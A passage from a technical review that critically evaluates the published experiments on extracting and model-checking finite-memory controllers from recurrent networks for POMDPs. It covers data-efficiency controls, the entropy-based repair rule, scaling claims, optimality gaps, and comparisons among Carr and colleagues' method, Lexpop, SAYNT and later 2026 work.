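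The two measurements are not independent, because a state is critical if the controller's value there misses a threshold. If values rise in general, the number of critical states must eventually fall. From the count, we also learn that the improvement reached many states, not just the initial state.

Carr and colleagues suggest that the policies for the two grid tasks need less data because there is no moving obstacle. This cannot explain the result for Navigation(5), since they describe the navigation task as having one.

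A curve can also flatten before the policy is optimal. The final controller for RockSample[4,4] earned 16.11, while a conventional POMDP solver reached 18.04. On Slippery(5), the loop reached 0.89, while PRISM found a policy with 0.93. One likely reason for the gap in RockSample is a workaround that forces the agent to check the nearest rock from time to time. Carr and colleagues call this workaround far from optimal.

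### Better data or just more data

In each round, the network gets more runs and more training. The new runs also start from critical states, and in the 2019 and 2021 versions a linear program adjusts the expert. Any of these changes could explain the rising curves. A fair test would train a second copy of the network equally long on the same number of ordinary runs, then compare the extracted controllers over several repetitions. None of the three papers by Carr and colleagues includes such a test.

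The omission matters because the amount of data grew. The initial training set for Navigation(5) had about 4,500 samples, while the entropy experiments on the same task used up to roughly 100,000. A network that starts with so little data might also have improved a great deal with more data from ordinary runs.

The 2020 and 2021 papers report the same results for the extracted controllers on all the Maze and Grid tasks, with running times that match to a hundredth of a second, so the later paper evidently reuses the earlier runs. Comparing these results therefore doesn't show the effect of the linear program, which the 2020 version doesn't use.

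For the five-state example, we can work out the missing comparison under the same assumptions as before. The network first goes up with probability 2/3. Ordinary runs repeat the expert's choices in the same proportions, so adding more of them changes nothing:

| Batches added | Success probability with ordinary runs | Success probability with guided runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.778 | 0.778 |
| 1 | 0.778 | 0.889 |
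| 2 | 0.778 | 0.926 |

In this example, the whole improvement comes from choosing the runs well, but the example assumes that the network already fits its data perfectly. If a network has seen too few examples, ordinary runs will also help. The grid experiments do not show which case applies.

Studies of other kinds of neural controller have made such comparisons, with mixed results:

- *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) describes a ground rover with a safe backup controller that takes over when the neural controller is about to do something dangerous. About 71,000 retraining updates from these situations improved the neural controller more than 3 million additional samples of ordinary training.
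- *NNSynth* (2021) compares two ways of using 250 passes through the training data. Training that alternated with the computation of a verified controller gave better results than uninterrupted training.
- *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) found no such benefit from adding data, including counterexamples, to an existing training set. A larger training set generated from scratch worked at least as well. A new set with extra examples of one known type of failure, near an intersection, did improve performance there.

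The closest evidence for finite-memory policies in POMDPs comes from tests that replace the worst-case model with a random or fixed one. These are proper controls because they change only the choice of model, not the training procedure. As described above, choosing the worst model helped a great deal on Galesloot and colleagues' largest set of models but hardly at all on a small one. RFSCNet is even closer to the repair loop because it also trains a recurrent network by imitation, and it gained clearly on two of its four tasks.

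These results show that using a model checker's output to choose what to train on can work better than choosing at random. They don't show that restarting from critical states works, because the choice was between whole models, not between states within one model. The goals also differ. A robust value is the value in the worst model, so training on that model directly targets the value to be improved. A specification such as P≥0.9(φ) concerns an average over the start states, and training mostly on the weakest ones can lower that average, as in the earlier one-move example.

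### Training data that follows the stage of the task

Carr and colleagues did run a direct comparison for another change to the training data, the task-aware variant, in which the expert and the critical states depend on the stage of the task.

| Task | Success probability, ordinary variant | Success probability, task-aware variant | Additional time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery(4) | 0.80 | 0.85 | 11% |
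| Slippery(5) | 0.89 | 0.91 | 67% |
| Slippery(10) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 132% |
| Slippery(20) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 39% |
| Navigation(4) | 0.92 | 0.91 | 11% |
| Navigation(5) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 45% |
| Navigation(10) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 25% |

The variant helps on the small Slippery grids, where the agent has to alternate between two places. PRISM's policy for Slippery(4) has a value of 0.90, so the task-aware data closed about half of the gap. On the larger Slippery grids, the ordinary variant's value was already close to 1, which left little room to improve. Results also improved slightly on the delivery task, where the agent visits one place and then another. On a five-by-five grid, the expected number of steps fell from 8.13 to 8.04, but the variant took 20 per cent more time.

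Navigation did not benefit because its formula, ¬X U G, is already about reaching a target, so the automaton adds nothing. This makes Navigation an accidental control, because the two variants should perform equally well there. Their values differ by at most 0.01. The 0.05 gain on Slippery(4) is clearly larger, although repeated runs on Slippery itself would be better evidence.

Carr and colleagues report that the task-aware variant takes "approximately 150%" more computation time than the ordinary one. Their figures show smaller increases, with a maximum of 132 per cent and an average of about 45 per cent across the Slippery and Delivery tasks. They may have meant that the variant takes about 150 per cent of the original time. The ordinary variant took about 17 hours on the largest navigation grid it could solve, while the task-aware variant exceeded the limit of almost 28 hours on the same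 grid.

The variant changes both the expert's demonstrations and the choice of critical states, so the comparison does not show which change helps. Carr and colleagues also do not say whether both variants used the same number of runs.

### Whether entropy points to the right repair

The loop chooses between its two repairs by measuring the entropy, or randomness, of the controller's choices at critical states. To study this measure, Carr and colleagues turned off the choice between repairs, fixed B_h at 1, 2 or 3, and kept adding guided training data. Entropy fell as the data grew. Controllers with more memory made less random choices when there was plenty of data, but more random choices on Navigation(5) when there was little. Carr and colleagues say the latter is probably because a poorly trained network has not yet learned a consistent way to update its hidden state, so additional nodes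 copy largely arbitrary behaviour.

This finding supports retraining a poorly trained network before giving its controller more memory, but it does not show that entropy can reliably identify such a network. The experiment covers only three settings of B_h, and unless B_h counts bottleneck units here, these are well below the six to eight nodes where most gains end. It also plots entropy without the controller's value, so it doesn't show whether the less random controllers were better. The 2020 version plots the entropy of the whole controller, while the loop's rule uses only the critical states.

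The rule has a more basic problem when a good policy needs to randomise. On Grid(10), a one-node controller that always goes up would get stuck at the top edge unless it started in the right-hand column, so it has to mix "up" and "right". Carr and colleagues themselves pointed out in 2019 that randomness can substitute for memory.

A policy with enough memory never needs randomness to maximise a probability or an expected reward in a single POMDP. A randomised policy's value is an average over deterministic policies, and at least one of them must do as well as the average. However, that deterministic policy may need many more nodes, so high entropy may again reflect too little memory rather than too little training data.

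In the five-state example, a one-node controller that goes up with probability 0.85 succeeds with probability 0.9. If the target is 0.95, a threshold of η = 0.5 leads to retraining because the controller's entropy, 0.61, exceeds it. However, the randomness is useful, and adding a second node would allow a perfect controller.

The number of actions also affects the result, because it is the base of the logarithm. An even split between two actions has an entropy of 1 if only two actions are available, 0.5 if there are four, and 0.27 if there are 13, as in RockSample[7,8]. With η = 0.5, the same split leads to retraining in the five-state example and to more memory in RockSample.

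A controller that has to work for several models may need to randomise even with unlimited memory. In the earlier example with two models, where left succeeds in one and right in the other, the best robust policy tosses a fair coin and has an entropy of 1. Hudák and colleagues expect such problems to require randomised controllers. Lexpop's training also rewards randomness to encourage exploration, and its networks did best in preliminary tests when they kept sampling their actions after training. High entropy in a Lexpop controller would therefore be a poor indicator of whether the network needs more data.

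The loop could avoid relying on entropy by first trying the repair that takes less computation. It would extract a controller with one more node, check it, and retrain only if the value did not improve.

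## Which approach handles larger models, and how good its policies are

In 2019 Carr and colleagues reported that their method improved on existing POMDP solvers by up to three orders of magnitude in both solving time and model size. In their 2020 paper they added that the method's policies came within 2 per cent of the best possible values. Their results support the claim about model size but not the one about solving time. The 2 per cent claim holds for fewer than half of the tasks where it can be checked.

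### The benchmark tasks

The experiments use six families of tasks. The grid's side has length c, except in Maze, which has c + 2 rows.

| Task | What the agent has to do | States | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation(c) | reach a goal without touching fixed obstacles or a moving one | c⁴ | 256 |
| Delivery(c) | visit one place and then another in as few steps as possible | c² | 256 |
| Slippery(c) | shuttle forever between two places on slippery ground | c² | 256 |
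| Maze(c) | find the exit, perceiving only the adjacent walls | 3c + 8 | 7 |
| Grid(c) | reach the top right corner of an empty grid, recognising only that corner | c² | 2 |
| RockSample[c, m] | drill the good ones among m rocks, then leave | 257 to 12,545 | 2 |

A Navigation state records the positions of both the agent and the moving obstacle, which gives c² · c² = c⁴ states. Carr and colleagues report higher counts, such as 4,045,840 states for Navigation(30), although 30⁴ is 810,000. They do not explain the difference. The reported count is exactly five times the calculated one for Delivery and close to five times for the larger Navigation grids, so their software probably adds an intermediate state for each of the four actions. The figures below are the reported counts.

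Carr and colleagues justify using grids as a minimal test, since a policy that is unsafe in such a simple world is unlikely to be safe in the real one. Passing the test is much weaker evidence about real-world safety than failing it.

### Where the older solvers ran out of memory

They compared their method with PRISM-POMDP, the extension of PRISM that plans on a grid of beliefs. For expected costs and rewards, they also compared it with the planning tool SolvePOMDP. The limits were 12 GB of memory and 100,000 seconds (almost 28 hours).

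PRISM-POMDP solved Navigation(4), which has 1,088 states, but ran out of memory on Navigation(5), which has 2,725. The extraction method handled Navigation(30), which has about 3,700 times as many states as Navigation(4), in 61,350 seconds, or about 17 hours.

| Task | States | Memoryless controller (2019) | Time (s) | Extracted controller (2021) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation(5) | 2,725 | 0.91 | 35 | 0.95 | 312 |
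| Navigation(10) | 49,060 | 0.79 | 823 | 0.85 | 2,561 |
| Navigation(20) | 798,040 | 0.96 | 4,712 | 0.98 | 8,173 |
| Navigation(30) | 4,045,840 | 0.95 | 25,191 | 0.97 | 61,350 |
| Navigation(40) | not given | timed out | – | timed out | – |

On the two largest grids it solved, the extracted controller was only 0.02 better than one with no memory. A larger grid still has only one moving obstacle, so the agent has more room to avoid it. The result for Navigation(30) shows that the software can process a very large model, but it is therefore weak evidence that the network can find a difficult policy.

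For grids of size 20 and above, Carr and colleagues trained the network on about a million samples from a ten-by-ten grid. The network matched the expert's decisions in about 90 per cent of these samples, roughly as often as on the small grids. Training on the smaller grid does not weaken the certificate, because the model checker still ran on the full-size grid.

The claim about solving time is harder to defend. The 2019 method's largest speed-up on a task that both it and the competing tool could solve was a factor of 60, on Maze(5), where PRISM-POMDP took 4,110 seconds and the 2019 method took 68. SolvePOMDP needed only 132 seconds for the same maze and found a better policy, with an expected cost of 12.04 instead of 14.40. In 2021 Carr and colleagues claimed the three orders of magnitude only for the number of states.

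### Checking the 2 per cent

The table covers the 15 tasks that at least one of the older solvers finished. It compares the better of their results with those of the controllers that Carr and colleagues extracted in 2021, using the ordinary variant without the task automaton. Navigation and Slippery are measured by probability, RockSample by reward and the rest by cost.

| Task | Older solver | Time (s) | Extracted controller | Time (s) | Shortfall |
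|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation(3) | 0.84 | 74 | 0.80 | 123 | 4.8% |
| Navigation(4) | 0.93 | 1,035 | 0.92 | 160 | 1.1% |
| Slippery(4) | 0.90 | 5 | 0.80 | 180 | 11.1% |
| Slippery(5) | 0.93 | 83 | 0.89 | 213 | 4.3% |
| Delivery(4) | 6.00 | 29 | 6.04 | 94 | 0.7% |
| Delivery(5) | 8.00 | 102 | 8.13 | 150 | 1.6% |
| Maze(1) | 4.30 | 0.1 | 4.33 | 80 | 0.7% |
| Maze(2) | 5.23 | 0.7 | 5.34 | 114 | 2.1% |
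| Maze(5) | 12.04 | 132 | 13.29 | 160 | 10.4% |
| Grid(3) | 2.88 | 0.1 | 2.90 | 87 | 0.7% |
| Grid(4) | 4.13 | 0.8 | 4.20 | 124 | 1.7% |
| Grid(5) | 5.42 | 2 | 5.91 | 250 | 9.0% |
| RockSample[4,4] | 18.04 | 0.4 | 16.11 | 114 | 10.7% |
| RockSample[5,5] | 19.23 | 621 | 15.00 | 251 | 22.0% |
| RockSample[7,8] | 21.46 | 20,458 | 19.53 | 2,146 | 9.0% |

The extracted controller comes within 2 per cent of the older solver's result on six of the 15 tasks, and the older solver was faster on 12. For Navigation(4) and RockSample[7,8], the solver returned a range and Carr and colleagues list its worse end, so the controller's true shortfall on those two tasks may be larger.

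Percentages can also make a loss look small. On Slippery(4), the extracted controller fails twice as often, with probability 0.20 instead of 0.10. In RockSample[7,8], driving to the exit earns 10. If the exit is worth the same in RockSample[5,5], good drilling can add 9.23, and the extracted controller gets only 5.00 of that.

The poor RockSample results come from the training data, in which the expert never checks a rock. The 2019 version, with one handwritten memory node per rock, earned more than automatic extraction did on all three RockSample tasks (17.71, 18.40 and 20.32). Carr and colleagues write that automatic extraction improves on handwritten memory in this group of benchmarks, but this is true only of the larger mazes and grids, not of RockSample.

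Some of the policies for larger tasks can be shown to be near-optimal without a solver, because no probability exceeds 1. The values of 0.98 on Navigation(20) and Slippery(10) and 0.99 on Slippery(20) must be within about 2 per cent of the optimum, and the 0.97 on Navigation(30) within 3 per cent. The 0.85 on Navigation(10) could be optimal or as much as 15 per cent below the optimum.

### A hard task with an easy solution

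Both older solvers ran out of memory on Grid(10), which has only 100 cells. The agent could be almost anywhere, so its beliefs spread over many states. The extraction method scaled to Grid(25), where it took 6,514 seconds to produce a controller with an expected cost of 35.32. Carr and colleagues report that this controller has 16 memory nodes.

A controller with two nodes does better. It goes up in one node and right in the other, and switches after every step. If the goal is x columns to the right and y rows up, the agent arrives after 2x steps or 2y − 1 steps, whichever is more, because the walls stop any surplus moves. Averaged over all starting cells except the goal, the expected cost is

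(1 / (c² − 1)) · Σₖ (4k² + k), with k running from 0 to c − 1.

For Grid(3), Grid(4) and Grid(5), this gives 2.88, 4.13 and 5.42, the same values the older solvers found. For Grid(10) it gives 11.97, compared with 12.92 for the extracted controller, and for Grid(25) it gives 31.89. The extracted controllers are therefore at least 8 per cent worse than the optimum on Grid(10) and at least 11 per cent worse on Grid(25).

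A direct search would find this controller easily. Each node has four possible actions and two possible next nodes, so there are only 8² = 64 deterministic controllers with two nodes, and a model checker can evaluate each on a chain of at most 1,250 pairs. Grid(25) is a small problem for a tool such as PAYNT, which searches through controllers, even though a planner that lists beliefs can't solve it. Carr and colleagues did not compare their method with a tool of that kind.

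### Where the time goes

On Navigation(5), training took 66 per cent of the time and verification 0.7 per cent, but these proportions change as the model grows. According to Carr and colleagues, Navigation(40) timed out mainly because building and checking the induced Markov chain took too long. Training on a smaller grid can reduce the computation needed for the network, but the check has to cover every reachable combination of state and memory node. With eight nodes, the four million states of Navigation(30) could give up to 32 million combinations. That is far below the billions of states that Carr and colleagues cite as feasible for model checkers, so their own software may have restricted model size more than the model checker did.

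### Lexpop against SAYNT

In 2026, Hudák and colleagues compared Lexpop with a stronger baseline than earlier work had used. This was SAYNT, which alternates between searching for controllers and exploring beliefs. On the same laptop processor, SAYNT had 30 minutes per model, while Lexpop needed about 23 minutes for training and 2 to 8 for extraction. SAYNT is deterministic, so it ran once, and Lexpop ran with ten random seeds. The table shows Lexpop's interquartile mean for the three-node controllers from the Gumbel-softmax network. Higher values are better, and the last three rows are probabilities.

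| Model | States | Observations | SAYNT | Lexpop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 22 | 8.59 | 8.54 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | 2,700 | −36.91 | −48.70 |
| network-3-8-20 | 17,000 | 2,200 | −10.45 | −7.70 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | 3,700 | −16.12 | −12.71 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 21,000 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 158,000 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 889 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

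Lexpop beat SAYNT on the five largest models. Hudák and colleagues tested the differences with a sign test, which only counts how many runs fall on each side of SAYNT's value. For each of these five models the p-value is about 0.001 (1/2¹⁰), the smallest value that ten runs can produce, so all ten runs beat SAYNT. On maze-10 the difference is not significant.

On rocks-16, Lexpop did worse than SAYNT in all ten runs, and its cost was about 32 per cent higher. The network itself reached only −48.17 in simulation, so almost all of the gap arose in training rather than extraction. Hudák and colleagues say SAYNT benefits from its full knowledge of the model on small problems like this one.

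On the large models, SAYNT mostly kept the memoryless controller it found at the start. It could not improve on that controller in the available time because there were too many beliefs and controllers to explore. More time might help, but the experiment does not test that.

Hudák and colleagues enlarged intercept-16 and evade-n17, which could favour a method built for large models. But the other five models come unchanged from the SAYNT developers' collection, and Lexpop won on three of them.

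The algorithm by Ho and colleagues gives both lower and upper bounds, but its implementation could not handle the large reachability models, which are about two orders of magnitude larger than the ones it had been tested on.

### No direct comparison with the 2021 method

Hudák and colleagues tried to include Carr and colleagues' 2021 method but could not get it to run. So nobody has measured how much reinforcement learning improves on imitating an expert that sees the state, or how the new extraction methods compare with the old one on the same POMDP.

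The published results do not allow a direct comparison of the two approaches. Both groups use a task called "maze" with the parameter 10, but Carr and colleagues' version has 38 states and Hudák and colleagues' has about 4,800.

Hudák and colleagues conclude that Lexpop handles state spaces that were previously infeasible. The results support this in comparison with SAYNT, but Lexpop's largest single model has 520,000 states, while Navigation(30) has 810,000 by the formula and over four million as listed. Lexpop does improve on the Navigation(30) experiment in other ways. It took half an hour instead of 17 hours, trained on the full model instead of a smaller one, and handled 158,000 observations instead of 256. Its largest models are also harder in a way that Navigation(30) is not, since SAYNT's memoryless controllers did badly on them. Navigation would make a good shared test because its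 formula only requires reaching a goal safely, which fits Lexpop's objectives.

Lexpop's recurrent layer has only 32 units, and larger networks brought no clear benefit. Hosseini and colleagues verified recurrent controllers with up to 64 units directly, so size alone does not rule out a proof about the network itself. The obstacles are the smooth functions in Lexpop's long short-term memory layer, the unlimited time horizon and the need to compute probabilities.

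### Later results from 2026

Two papers from May 2026 take other routes, and neither compares its method with Lexpop. Zhou and colleagues plan with beliefs and support all of LTL. Their largest product of model and automaton has 43,200 states, and on a single processor thread both the preparation and the planning took about three minutes each. The values fell sharply with size, however. These are the probabilities for two tasks on a grid with traps:

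| Grid | Reach G1 and avoid traps | Visit G1 infinitely often and avoid traps |
|---|---|---|
| 50 × 50 | 0.334 | 0.530 |
| 100 × 100 | 0.272 | 0.308 |
| 120 × 120 | 0.000 | 0.058 |

An agent that visits G1 infinitely often also reaches it once, so the best possible value in the first column cannot be lower than in the second. Yet the planner's values in the first column are lower on every grid. On the smallest grid, it missed a policy that was better by about 0.2. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the first formula's larger automaton, which has three states instead of two and so needs more simulations and a deeper search. The low values on the 120 × 120 grid therefore reflect the limits of the search and do not show that the tasks are impossible.

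In a third task, the agent must avoid traps and, if it ever visits G2, visit G1 later. The planner reached 1.000 on all three grids in about a quarter of a second, but an agent can satisfy this formula by staying away from G2.

Zhou and colleagues argue against finite-state controllers because the results depend heavily on the number of nodes, and finding the right number is undecidable in general. Their experiment tests only a deterministic one-node controller, which fails on a small example. Lexpop's results on much larger models suggest that controllers with only a few nodes often perform well.

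Chakraborty and colleagues build a controller from the output of DESPOT, a sampling planner, and report that their prototype solves safety problems that are difficult for existing formal tools. DESPOT discounts future rewards, and at its default factor of 0.95 an accident 50 steps away counts for only 8 per cent as much as an immediate one. The planner may therefore neglect late dangers, which the model checker would then detect. For goals without a deadline, Chakraborty and colleagues limit the number of steps, because no finite run can show that an "eventually" requirement has been violated. A controller that meets the requirement within the limit also meets it without one.

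Chakraborty and colleagues also write that controllers extracted from recurrent networks come without formal guarantees. Extraction alone gives none, but Carr and colleagues and Hudák and colleagues check their controllers with a model checker, as Chakraborty's group does. That group recommends its method as one of several to try on a given problem. The results in this section support that advice, since SAYNT did best on rocks-16, Lexpop did best on the large models, and searching 64 controllers would be enough for Grid(25).

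### What the benchmarks leave out

The largest models are paired only with simple formulas. Navigation(30) has four million states, but its formula, ¬X U G, amounts to reaching a target. Among Carr and colleagues' tasks, only Slippery has a formula about infinite behaviour, and its largest version has 11,980 states. Zhou and colleagues' largest product for such a formula has 28,800 states. Lexpop doesn't directly support such formulas, so its results don't show how well training would work for them.

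All the models are also discrete. A real robot's position and speed are continuous, so an engineer would first have to divide them into finitely many states and show that the division preserves the property to be proved. Carr and colleagues named continuous state spaces as future work in 2019, but their 2020 and 2021 experiments still use finite models.

Every experiment assumes a known model. Lexpop's training needs only simulated runs, so it could in principle use a simulator whose probabilities are not specified, but verification needs those probabilities. Hudák and colleagues plan to extend their extraction network towards learning the model as well.
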